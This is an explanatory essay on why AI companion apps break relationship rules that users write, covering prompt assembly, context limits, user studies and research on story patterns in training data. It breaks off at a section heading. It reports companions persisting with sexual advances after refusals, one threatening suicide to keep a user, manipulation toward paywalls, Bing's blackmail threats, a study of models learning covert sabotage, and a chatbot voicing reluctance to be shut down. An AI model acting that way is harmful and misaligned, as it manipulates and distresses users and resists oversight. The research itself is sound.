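# Why AI companions follow story conventions instead of the rules their users write

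## What a companion app does with the rules a user writes

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a continuing character, such as a friend, a spouse or a figure in a shared story. Companion and role-play apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai let users define that character in writing. *Persona text* is everything a user writes to define the character: backstory, traits, memories and rules. A *rule* is a statement in the persona text that limits what the character may do. The companies encourage users to write rules. For example, Character.AI invited users to add "backstory, rules, context" to a feature named Story Memory and promised "Characters that never forget" (*new Memory update*, 2026).

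Some users find that the character breaks a rule anyway, following a plot familiar from novels and television. For example, a devoted girlfriend confesses an affair, or a rival turns up. Plot patterns that are common in a given kind of fiction are called *genre conventions*, or tropes. No known study has measured the whole process, from the rule a user types to the reply that contradicts it, so any explanation has to combine findings about its parts.

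In an invented example, a user creates a character named Mara and writes, "Mara is faithful to me and has no other partner." After weeks of messages, Mara says she must confess something about a man named Daniel. To judge whether anything went wrong, and what, we need to know what the app did with the rule after the user entered it in the form and before Mara replied.

### How a language model writes a reply

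Mara's lines come from a language model, which the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. More precisely, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

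Because of the random draw, the same input can produce a confession on one attempt and a remark about dinner on the next. The model continues from its own text as well as the user's. Once Mara's reply opens with "There is something I have to tell you", every later word has to fit that opening, and a confession fits it better than a remark about dinner.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. The model first goes through *pretraining*, where it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a guessing game in which the model guesses each word in turn. After a wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the right word more likely. For models whose makers disclose their data, most of the text comes from web snapshots, and the rest includes more carefully chosen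 material such as Wikipedia and books.

*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into one that acts as an assistant or plays a character. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then train it on pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred, and often on problems with checkable answers. The model still produces one token after another, and a rule in its input can only make some continuations less probable, so "Daniel and I have been seeing each other" remains possible.

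The rule can have even that effect only if the model connects it with the words it is now producing. The model does this through *attention*, which sets how much each earlier token counts in computing the next one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about a woman and the damage to "her home", where one attention component links "her" to the earlier "she". Attention can similarly carry information from "Mara is faithful to me", near the top of the input, to a line the model is writing thousands of words later.

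Beyond its general training, the model's only information about Mara is what the app puts into the *context window* for each reply. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes that reply. Chatting with Mara does not normally change the model's weights. According to Google's *Manage application history*, a guide for developers, most models have a maximum number of tokens for input and output combined, which is one reason an app cannot send an entire long conversation with every request.

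### From the form to the model's input

SillyTavern, a program that people run on their own computers and connect to a language model of their choice, is a convenient example because its developers have documented in detail how a user's rule reaches the model. The user types the rule about fidelity into a box labelled Description. SillyTavern's *Character Design* recommends this box for all the important facts because the program includes it in every request. The program also includes the character's name, personality summary and scenario every time, but it drops sample dialogue block by block as the conversation fills the context window, unless the user has chosen to keep it.

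When the user sends a message, the program joins many pieces of text into one, the *prompt*. According to SillyTavern's *Prompts*, the developers' general instruction to the model usually comes first. By default, it is a single sentence asking for the character's next reply "in a fictional chat" with the user. So the app labels the conversation as fiction before the user's rule appears, in a sentence the user did not write and may never have looked at.

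The persona text, which contains the rule, comes next, along with any notes the program has retrieved from storage. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, and then the new one. Users can add a last block, the post-history instructions, after their own message. The developers write that models usually give this block priority over the opening instruction, but they base this on practical experience and report no tests. According to SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager*, users can also drag blocks into a new order, place one in the middle of the chat history, and choose whether each is labeled "system", "user" or "assistant", which tells the model who is supposed to be speaking.

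A rule stored as a retrieved note may not reach the model. SillyTavern's *World Info* describes a feature in which each note has keywords, and the program normally adds the note to the prompt only if one of them occurs in the last few messages. Suppose the user had stored the rule about Mara's fidelity there, under "faithful" and "partner", instead of in the Description box. A scene in which Mara turns her phone face down and goes quiet contains neither word, so the model writes the next line without the rule in its prompt. Even a match may not help, because the notes share a token budget, and the program stops adding them when it runs out. A user can avoid the keyword problem by marking a note as constant. Another setting selects notes by similarity of meaning, but the developers acknowledge that nobody can predict exactly which notes it will pick.

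How soon the app drops older text depends on the size of the context window. In SillyTavern's example of an old, very small window of 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token character takes up half the space, and the rest holds about three exchanges at 200 to 300 tokens a response. Current windows are far larger. Storychat, another character app, offers 8K on its free plan and 64K on its most expensive one, and lets users pay for up to 1M. At 250 tokens a message, 8,000 tokens hold about thirty messages and 64,000 hold about 250, minus whatever the persona text takes up. A user who talks to a companion every evening can pass 250 messages within weeks. If Mara's promise to be faithful appears only in the first day's chat, it may have dropped out of the window by then, whereas the app sends the same words again with every message if they are in the Description box.

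Chai's persona text is also always in the window, but it can fill at most half of it, according to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for people who submit models to the app. The default window is 512 tokens, so the limit is 256, and the program cuts longer text from the end. With those settings, a user who wrote 300 tokens about Mara's childhood and put the rule last would have lost the rule before the first message.

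The ingredients of a Character.AI prompt include the character, pinned memories, a description of the user, the conversation history and any experiments the company is running, according to a post on prompt design by its engineer James Groeneveld (translated into Chinese as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*). The company's prompt-building tool can shorten a chat that has grown too long by removing the oldest messages first, according to the tool's PyPI page, *Prompt Poet*. It often removes more than it needs to, because moving the cut-off point less often saves computation.

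None of these descriptions includes a program that checks the finished reply against the rule. SillyTavern's developers say that inserting a retrieved note guarantees nothing about the reply, which depends on how well the model uses the information.

### Five explanations of one reply

Mara's line about Daniel does not yet contradict anything, since he could be a brother she never mentioned or a man she owes money. If she goes on to say that she has been sleeping with him since the spring, the reply is a *breach*, meaning a reply that contradicts a rule. An *override* is a breach that occurs even though the rule was in the model's input, the rule was clear, and the user had not set it aside. Only an override raises the question of why a model would follow a story convention instead of an instruction it had received. Several other, more ordinary causes can produce exactly the same reply.

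**The rule was not in the input.** The app may have cut it or never retrieved it. The form shows what the user typed, not what the app sent. Checking for the rule requires the finished prompt for that particular reply, because the next message may trigger different notes. SillyTavern users can open this prompt from an icon on the reply. The whole prompt is worth checking, since SillyTavern's developers warn that when the program has to estimate token counts, parts of a prompt near the size limit, including character definitions, may drop out.

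**The rule was vague.** "Has no other partner" is in the present tense, so an affair that ended last year arguably doesn't break it. "Faithful" may or may not rule out a kiss or a year of letters. The rule can also be read as describing only how things stand when the story opens, when the user meant it to limit what happens in the story. A human co-writer might ask what the user meant, but Jurafsky and Martin report that language models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so act on wrong assumptions about what people want. The negative wording in the second half of the rule may also cause trouble, since Replika advises users against negative statements. A fair test of vagueness is to show only the rule and the reply to several people who do not know the user, and ask whether one contradicts the other. If they disagree, it is hard to fault the model for picking one reading.

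**The user steered the story there.** Sometimes the user openly sets the rule aside by proposing a jealousy plot. More often, probably, it happens gradually. The user asks Mara who keeps texting her, she says it is nobody, and he presses. He has not asked for an affair, but he has helped set up a scene that usually contains one. According to SillyTavern's developers, a model treats the opening instruction as old information that the chat history has since updated. They therefore advise users to correct an unwanted reply at once rather than continue as if it were right. Two careful readers could disagree about whether pressing Mara about her phone amounts to setting the rule aside.

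The app may also contribute to the steering. Melting (2025), a character-chat service, announced a change that helps it remember new facts from the conversation even when they conflict somewhat with the character's settings. *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny* (Kim, 2026) reports that a Character.AI feature named Facts automatically records details about characters and the relationships among them. With features like these, a joke about Daniel from last month could return as an established fact in the same prompt as the rule it contradicts. To find such a conflict, one has to read the stored memories together with the full transcript, including any messages the user edited or regenerated.

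**The app changed its model.** Replika combines its own language models with those of other companies and with scripted dialogue, and says it is constantly working on the system. AI Engineer's *Character.ai*, a profile of the company, dates its shift towards building on open-source models to 2025. A new model can break a rule that the old one kept for months. If the rule was clear and in the input, this still counts as an override, but the switch explains its timing, rather than something about the conversation, such as its length or romantic tone. A switch can also bring a smaller context window or a new prompt template, which may leave the rule out of the input. Identifying this cause requires a dated record of which model and settings produced each reply. For Replika, the record would also have to show whether the line came from a model or a script.

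If the finished prompt contains the rule, outside readers find it clear, nothing in the transcript sets it aside and the model is the same as last week's, the reply was an override. A single override is little evidence of the cause, because the model chooses each word partly at random. A more useful test is to run the saved prompt many times with the rule and many times without it. The model's *default* is what it has the character do without any persona text, and deleting one rule shows how much that rule alone changes the story. Suppose Mara confesses to an affair in 30 of 100 runs without the rule and in 6 of 100 with it. The rule then works, imperfectly, and the user happened to get one of the infrequent failures. If the count is about 30 both times, the rule has no effect in that scene. Further runs could remove the questions about the phone, or use last month's model, to test the rival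 explanations one at a time.

A patient SillyTavern user could do most of this, but customers of the hosted apps mostly cannot. According to Kim, Character.AI has since May 2026 shown users what occupies a character's memory and warned them as it fills up. This may help them find out whether a rule is missing, but it doesn't show the full prompt. Replika shows some memories in a tab and keeps others in what it calls a deeper system, drawn from patterns in the whole conversation history. The companies can check more easily than their customers. The PyPI page for Character.AI's tool includes a command that prints the finished prompt, so an engineer with access to the chat could see whether the sentence about Mara was there when Daniel came up.

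## Reports of companions that break relationship rules

Some companions confess to affairs. The largest collection of examples comes from r/replika, a Reddit forum where Replika users post screenshots of their chats. In *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 35,390 of these screenshots, posted by 10,149 people between March 2017 and March 2023. They sorted the screenshots by the kind of harmful behaviour they contained and classed 314 as infidelity.

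A user discovered that their companion had been having sex with others, which the companion described as "worth it!" The user felt hurt and betrayed, and wrote the sentence that became the paper's title. The researchers dropped that title when they published the study in 2025. In another screenshot, the companion mentions an embarrassing thought and says it has a crush on someone, and the user asks whether it is cheating.

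### What the count of 314 means

Two of the researchers began with 400 screenshots and a list of harms from earlier work on AI. The list didn't cover much of what they found, including manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity, so they used research on human relationships to revise it into 13 categories. Infidelity covers anything a user might see as cheating, including a romantic attachment to someone else or hints of sex with others. The two researchers then separately coded a second batch of 400. Their agreement was above 0.67 in every category on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided another 1,200 screenshots between them and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, code the remaining 33,390 using definitions and examples of each category.

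GPT-4o's codes matched the human ones on the first 2,000 screenshots with a kappa of 0.66. The researchers also checked 30 of the screenshots it had flagged in each category, with a kappa of 0.75. These scores are acceptable for the whole scheme, but they are weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4o identified infidelity. If infidelity was as common in the hand-coded set as in the rest, the set contained only about 18 cases. The second check covered only screenshots that GPT-4o had flagged, so it could not find any that the model had missed. GPT-4o also seems to have applied the harm label more readily than people did. The human coders found harm in 454 of 2,000 screenshots, or 23%, against about 29% for the full collection. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so some of the 314 infidelity cases may be false positives.

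The 314 make up 3% of the 10,314 screenshots judged harmful and about 0.9% of all the screenshots. Neither percentage measures how often companions cheat, because users chose what to post. Users are more likely to post a shocking confession on Reddit than small talk, which raises the percentages, but embarrassment keeps some from posting, which lowers them. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied 22,374 posts about Character.AI and counted 552 in which users felt or feared shame about others seeing their chats. One user wrote "my life is over" if an acquaintance ever saw them.

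A larger problem is that the screenshots don't record what users had written about their companions. Zhang and colleagues count infidelity as the violation of a relational rule, but that rule can be an expectation the user brings from human relationships. The 314 could include users who never mentioned fidelity and users who repeatedly asked the companion who else it was seeing. The researchers distinguish harmful behaviour that the AI starts from behaviour that the user starts, but a screenshot usually shows only a few turns, and whoever speaks first in it did not necessarily raise the subject. From these data, anywhere from none to all of the 314 could be overrides of a rule the user wrote.

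The software was also much weaker than today's, and some of the offending lines may have come from Replika's scripts. According to a timeline in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), the app used OpenAI's early model GPT-2 from March 2020, gained access to GPT-3 that June, and replaced it with its own version of GPT-2 around January 2021. Models of that generation lost track of many kinds of facts, so an affair in a 2021 chat may have nothing to do with story conventions.

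### Advances after a refusal

Complaints about sexual advances are more informative, because users often mention what they had told the companion beforehand. They are also more common. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 screenshots of sexual misconduct, more than five times the number for infidelity.

Namvarpour and colleagues looked at such complaints in reviews of Replika on the Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they had 35,105 negative ones. An OpenAI model identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers rejected 240, leaving 800. In 177 of the 800, users described advances that persisted, often after they had written "no" or "stop". In 85, the app's controls failed to stop the advances, even though users had voted replies down, ordered the companion to stop, or chosen a relationship such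 as friend, mentor or sibling in the app's settings. One reviewer had chosen the brother setting to prevent flirting, but the companion still flirted.

The brother setting is the closest thing to a known rule in the Replika data. The user chose it to limit what the character would do, and there is little doubt about what it meant. But it was a menu choice rather than persona text, and the reviewer could not see how, if at all, it changed the model's input. Many reviews are even vaguer, including 317 in which the user complained of harassment without enough detail to show how it came about.

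Some of these advances look more like a sales tactic than a storytelling tendency. In 93 reviews, users complained that the companion started a romantic or sexual conversation and then the app offered a paid subscription to continue it. Others received blurred intimate pictures, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. Complaints rose after September 2022, when the app began to let companions send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews around the time male companions could send erotic ones. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The timing cannot prove that the features caused the complaints, but it fits a change to the product better than a constant tendency of the model.

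Users of more recent apps report similar behaviour. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions on Character.AI, Kindroid, ChatGPT, Grok and other services, and 13 of them also shared excerpts of their chats. One woman was typing about a dinner scene on Character.AI when her companion started making sexual remarks. She told it to stop, and it apologised but then did it again. A user of another app, Maoxiang, argued with her companion because it turned every subject to sex, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Both women stated their limits plainly, but in the chat rather than in the persona text.

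*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that a small group of Reddit users were surprised or annoyed at how easily chatbots steered conversations into romantic and sexual role-play. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, reports that few users found their companions' sexual behaviour appropriate. Some users, however, complained that their companions refused intimacy. One could not even kiss the neck of a character they had had sex with a month earlier. Users often made such complaints after an app had apparently tightened its restrictions.

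### Jealousy and accusations

In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, the infidelity plot also appears in reverse, with the companion accusing the user. The Maoxiang user was playing a student in a lecture given by her companion, a professor. She tried to follow the lecture, but the companion kept bringing up the male student in the next seat and accused her of being unfaithful, and she had to explain herself repeatedly. Another woman mentioned her real boyfriend to her Character.AI companion, which asked why she had another man. She began calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend", and the companion reacted slightly better.

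The users disliked these scenes, which follow familiar plots, but the scenes may not have broken any rule. The rule "Mara is faithful to me" does not forbid Mara to be jealous, and a writer might even take it as a reason to make her jealous. A user who wants neither affairs nor accusations has to rule out both. Another interviewee noticed that arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages and led to a paywall, which raises the separate question of whether companies train or design companions to keep people talking.

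### Characters that ignore their descriptions

Character.AI users come closer to reporting that a model overrode written rules, because many of them write their own characters and complain that the text is ignored. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed 148 posts by users under 18 on the company's official server on the chat platform Discord, mostly from December 2024 to March 2025. Unwanted romance was a frequent complaint. A 13-year-old protested that all the characters kept getting jealous and did not act "HOW THE DESCRIPTION SAYS". Another user, who mostly played siblings, reported that the characters insisted on romance and claimed that the user's character was adopted. In that case the family tie did affect the model's output, which removed it as an obstacle to romance with the kind of plot twist a novelist might use.

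Ma and colleagues report the clearest example of a companion following a genre convention instead of a written fact. A user had specified that a character was 5 feet 3 inches tall and shorter than the user, who was 5 feet 5. The model still wrote that the character "towers over you", a stock phrase in romance for a dominant or protective man. The researchers conclude that narrative patterns from the training data had a stronger effect than the user's instruction. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single post, and nobody checked whether the height was in the model's input when it wrote the line.

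Other complaints fit this explanation badly. Users in the Discord community that Blake and colleagues studied described characters in wheelchairs who walked and ran, and blind characters who suddenly saw. No genre calls for this, and it looks more like a model falling back on what characters usually do. One user objected that characters written to be evil would suddenly announce "I don't murder people", so characters can become more cautious than their descriptions as well as more dramatic. Blake and colleagues suggest that the underlying model leans towards romance, that the system retains users' definitions poorly, and that moderation has gaps. They based these suggestions on users' posts and did not test them on the model.

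Characters on Character.AI often create drama because somebody asked for it. Relationship drama with male characters is among the most popular themes of the site's public characters, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). A person may also chat with a public character without having read its description. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman who fell for a character that another user had based on a book she did not know. It seemed a gentleman at first, then insulted her and objected to the dress she wanted to wear to a party. The character in the book had a mental illness, so the companion may have been following its persona text.

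### How users try to train their characters

Users work hard to make characters behave as they want. Ma and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model to sort the Reddit posts in their study and counted 1,441 about "training" a character. The advice includes filling the description to its length limit and adding sample dialogue, which one user found worked best. When a reply goes wrong, users ask for another version or edit the text themselves because they believe the next reply will move in the same direction. One user whose character kept forgetting the plot wrote a summary every four messages, partly to remind the character that it was not supposed to be nice.

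Most of this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not training in the technical sense. Ratings may be an exception, since a company can use them to train a later model. One user thought that characters had become dominant because other people had put their "craziest fantasies" into the chats, and some Replika users likewise blamed "toxic users" for what they called "toxicbots". Zhang and colleagues could not confirm this.

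Users also reported successes. One wrote that a full paragraph of personality and traits "always works", and another that telling a character to stop, then deleting the request to keep the story tidy, works too. These methods could be tested, but the posts do not show which works better because nobody compared them on the same character and scene.

### How users feel about it

The distress in these reports can be severe. Reviewers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described panic attacks, sleepless nights and feeling "traumatized" by Replika's advances. One had installed the app because of anxiety and was crying while writing the review. In 39 reviews, people who had wanted a friend or a therapist were disappointed that Replika pursued them romantically, and 24 said that sexual behaviour had spoiled the support they came for. The 21 reviewers who identified themselves as minors expressed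 disgust more often than fear. The woman with the possessive Character.AI companion told Chen and Hiniker that it threatened to kill itself when she tried to leave. She knew it was not a real person but was still frightened, and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

No one knows how common such reactions are. Zhang and colleagues did not study the effects on users, and most of the posts they collected do not mention feelings. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the automatic coding of emotions agreed only moderately with the human coders, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

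A user's distress also doesn't show that a character broke a rule. One Character.AI user asked to play a scene in which a partner who had cheated was trying to make amends. When the partner said "you just weren't enough for me", the user realised they were crying.

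## How stories in the training data suggest what a character does next

Ma and colleagues suspected that narrative patterns in the training data explained why the short character "towers over" a taller user. This fits a broader hypothesis that a model playing a character continues the kind of story the conversation resembles. If a chat with Mara reads like the middle of a novel about an affair, the next line will tend to fit that novel, which can conflict with the user's rule.

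In an early account, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model acquires a large stock of character types and plots from the novels, screenplays, biographies and other texts it learns from. The description that opens a chat is short, and the conversation extends or overwrites it, so the part the chatbot plays depends heavily on which familiar plot the conversation has come to resemble. Love triangles, one of their examples, are so common in fiction that a chatbot with the right cues "will begin to role-play the rejected lover".

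Shanahan and colleagues were writing a few months after Microsoft built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. In February 2023, users reported that the Bing chatbot had threatened them with blackmail or claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that users can lead a chatbot, sometimes unintentionally, to play a part its designers never intended. They did not test this explanation on Bing. They were also thinking mainly of *base models*, which have only been pretrained, whereas companion apps generally use models that have also had post-training.

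A person who plays Twenty Questions picks an object at the start, but a chatbot doesn't have to. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if the user gives up guessing, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, who Daniel is may still be undecided when his name first comes up. One version of the next reply could make him Mara's brother and another her lover, and whichever version the user keeps becomes part of the story.

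### Which stories the models learned from

For some early models, we know roughly which stories these were. Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT both learned from BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the original files and found 26.1% of the books in the romance folder. Fantasy came second with 13.6%, and a separate vampire folder held 5.4%. These percentages include duplicates, because only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique and some appeared in several folders. Romance made up a larger share of BookCorpus than of the whole Smashwords catalogue.

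BookCorpus contains just under a billion words, which is tiny by current standards. Much less is known about the fiction in newer training data. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. But books are only part of such a model's training data, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the whole is fiction.

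Training data also includes stories about people in conflict from sources other than novels. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, studied Dolma, a public collection of more than three trillion tokens. They trained a program to score about 13 million passages on features such as conflict and how much the text presents events from one person's point of view. Passages from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, scored high on both, while those from Wikipedia scored low. So a model may learn how people confess to affairs from forum posts as well as from novels. The researchers over-sampled narrative text, so their data cannot show how common it is in Dolma. They also did not count plots, so it remains unknown how often a declaration of fidelity in such data comes before an affair.

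According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have hardly investigated how narrative text affects a model.

Roland and So tested, on a small scale, whether training on novels helps a model predict words in fiction. They trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of Smashwords novels. They then hid words in novels that neither version had seen. The Wikipedia version predicted 54% of the hidden words correctly, and the mixed version predicted 66%. Since the two differed only in their training text, the novels caused the improvement.

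Roland and So also looked for the passages where the novels had helped BERT most, and kept the top one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all included both a man and a woman. Nearly all came from a turning point or climax, such as a fight, a first meeting or a sexual encounter. This suggests that BERT learned a good deal from the novels about dramatic moments between people. But the researchers judged for themselves what counted as a turning point, using a broad definition, and random passages from romances and thrillers might look much the same. BERT is also an old, small model that mainly fills in blanks.

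### How a rule can work and still be outweighed

A formula makes the hypothesis easier to examine:

P(reply | text) = Σ P(type | text) × P(reply | type, text)

The left side is the probability of a particular reply, given all the text in the context window. For each type of story that the text might belong to, we multiply the probability of the reply in a story of that type by a weight, P(type | text), which is the probability that the text belongs to that type. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all the types.

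As an example with invented numbers, suppose Mara's chat can belong to only two types of story, betrayal or steady romance. Without any rule, betrayal has a weight of 0.30 and steady romance 0.70. The chance that Mara's next reply confesses an affair is 0.05 in a betrayal story and 0.001 in a steady romance, so the overall chance is 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.001, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose the user writes that Mara is faithful and has no other partner, and this rule cuts the weight of the betrayal story to 0.05. The chance of a confession falls by nearly four fifths, to 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.3%.

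Then the user asks who keeps texting her. Suppose a jealous question is ten times as likely in a betrayal story as in a steady romance. The odds of a betrayal story rise from 5:95 to 50:95, which gives it a weight of about 0.34. The weight of a steady romance falls to 0.66, and the chance of a confession rises to 1.8%.

| Persona text and conversation | Weight of betrayal story | Chance of a confession in the next reply |
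|---|---|---|
| No rule, no jealous question | 0.30 | 1.6% |
| Rule, no jealous question | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Rule and jealous question | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Jealous question, no rule | 0.81 | 4.1% |

The rule still lowers the chance of a confession, which would have risen to 4.1% after the question without it. But that single question raised the chance by more than the rule lowered it, so a confession is now slightly more likely than it was before the user wrote anything about fidelity. If Mara does confess, the weight of the betrayal story rises to about 0.96, and the next reply starts from that weight. Asking "How long has this been going on?" is unlikely to lower it.

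The formula is arithmetic and holds for any consistent set of probabilities and any way of sorting stories. The hypothesis is that models behave as if they sorted text this way, so that the events of a genre become more or less likely together. If so, a jealous question should make a confession more likely, but also a hidden letter, a suitcase in the hall or a rival at the door. Changing only the genre named in the prompt, from domestic thriller to light comedy, should change how often Mara strays under the same rule.

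No known study has measured these weights in a companion app. They would also depend on post-training, which can flatten the stories that models write.

### What happens when researchers change the stories

The most direct evidence that a chatbot can take on the habits of fictional people comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026). The researchers used a language model to write thousands of short stories with only human characters, in which one person gives another advice. In some, the person asking for help insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. They then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 stories at a time.

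They tested the trained model as an ordinary assistant in conversations about topics such as cooking, finance and home safety. When 100 of the 6,000 stories contained sabotage, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The sets of stories were the same size and differed in how many contained sabotage, so the sabotage stories caused the change. The pattern is similar to the one feared in Mara's case, because a cue in the conversation sets off behaviour that characters in stories have shown after similar cues.

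Models can pick up the habits from a story's narration, even when nothing the characters say shows them. In another experiment, the advisers gave good help with spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that hinted they disliked the work. The researchers fine-tuned a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on these stories and asked it to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories and 66% after training on stories in which the advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

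In the experiment most relevant to companion apps, researchers trained an assistant on a mix of stories about helpful advisers and stories about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers swapped the two topics in half of the runs, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant took up the helpful characters' topic in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' topic in about 10%. When the researchers added an instruction that made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive characters' topic became the more common one.

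So a short description of a character can bring out habits it does not mention, because similar characters had them in the training stories. If this holds for romance, a user who describes Mara as passionate and secretive may find that she also does other things passionate, secretive women do in novels. *Story Imprinting* shows that stories can change a model's default behavior, but it did not test romance or whether a habit learned from stories overrides a written rule that forbids it.

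Fine-tuning on thousands of similar stories also differs from pretraining, where stories are mixed with everything else. When the researchers fine-tuned a base model on stories mixed with other text, roughly as in pretraining, the characters' habits carried over much more weakly. On the other hand, real training data surely contain far more stories about affairs than about people who suddenly talk about bees. For evidence from actual pretraining, *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated which documents most influenced a chatbot's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

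### Switching off the story-telling parts of a model

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, changed the models themselves rather than the training data. They looked for *features*, or recurring patterns of activity inside a model, that become stronger the more story-like a text is. A text counted as more story-like if its characters were more prominent, its events followed one another more clearly and its setting was more vivid. They found 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of those they examined, in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta.

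They then switched these features off. The model's stories became much less story-like, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of texts without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, at least two of them judged the text written with the random features switched off to be more like a story.

Switching off the features most closely tied to characters had the largest effect. With only that group off, a request for a story about repairing a bicycle produced advice on repairing bicycles. Switching off the character features also disrupted the order of events more than switching off the features tied to events. Plot in these models therefore seems to depend heavily on the features that represent people and their experiences, which are also the subject of most persona text.

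This is causal evidence that the models contain components that make text into a story. But Liu and colleagues did not look for components that produce particular genres or tropes, so their results don't explain why a model would write about an affair rather than a happy marriage. They also studied only base models with at most eight billion weights. Some of the features they found seem to respond mainly to punctuation, so "story-like" partly means that sentences end the way they do in stories.

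### Characters who know too much

Readers of novels often know things that a character does not. A model that continues a scene the way a novel would might have the character mention those things anyway. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested how often this happens. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, while a character who speaks no Spanish stands nearby. When another character asks what the mechanics said, the character who speaks no Spanish talks about a mirror in the warehouse.

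There were 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as the object and the place. Zhang counted how often a reply used the fact from its own scene and subtracted how often it used the twin's fact, so that lucky guesses cancelled out. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could hear or understand, most answered correctly. In the language scenes where they answered correctly, the difference was still 68 points.

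Adding a plain sentence that the character did not speak the language lowered the figure by 33 points, but six models stayed between 39 and 69 points. This comes close to measuring an override, because the input stated what the character could not understand and the reply contradicted it. However, the added sentence limited what the character knew rather than how it should act, and the scenes did not involve love or loyalty.

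Zhang suggests fiction in the training data as one explanation, and one of the experiments fits it. When Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, the figures were 76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87 when the models played the character on the same questions. The models may therefore write as an all-knowing author even when told to be someone in the scene. But Zhang did not vary the training data, so the experiment does not show that fiction is the cause.

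Other findings suggest that fiction is only part of the explanation. The companion's question invites an answer, and post-training rewards models for answering questions. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, the figure for the unknown language fell from 82 points to 53. Using a larger model did not help. In the Qwen3.5 family, the figure rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one with nine billion weights, perhaps because the smallest made less use of the hidden speech.

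Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored at most 9 points in the main tests. Their makers presumably trained them on plenty of fiction too, so later training can apparently suppress the habit. The improvement is not always stable. When Zhang changed the wording and layout of the prompt in another set of scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points.

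Zhang eliminated the problem in the open-weight models by limiting the input to what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In a test that also covered hidden actions and private messages, this lowered the average from 61 points to zero, and the characters still used the facts they were allowed to know. This method requires a program that tracks who knows what. Without one, a model can first list what the character perceives and then answer from the list. This reduced the problem by about 65%, but some models put the forbidden facts on the list.

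For a companion, the remedy could help with secrets. If the app stores a note that the user is planning a surprise party, it can leave the note out of the prompt until Mara finds out. It could also withhold an old joke about Daniel before the model uses it as evidence of an affair. But the app cannot remove the idea of an affair this way, because the idea comes from the model's training, not the prompt.

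### Does a promise of fidelity foreshadow an affair?

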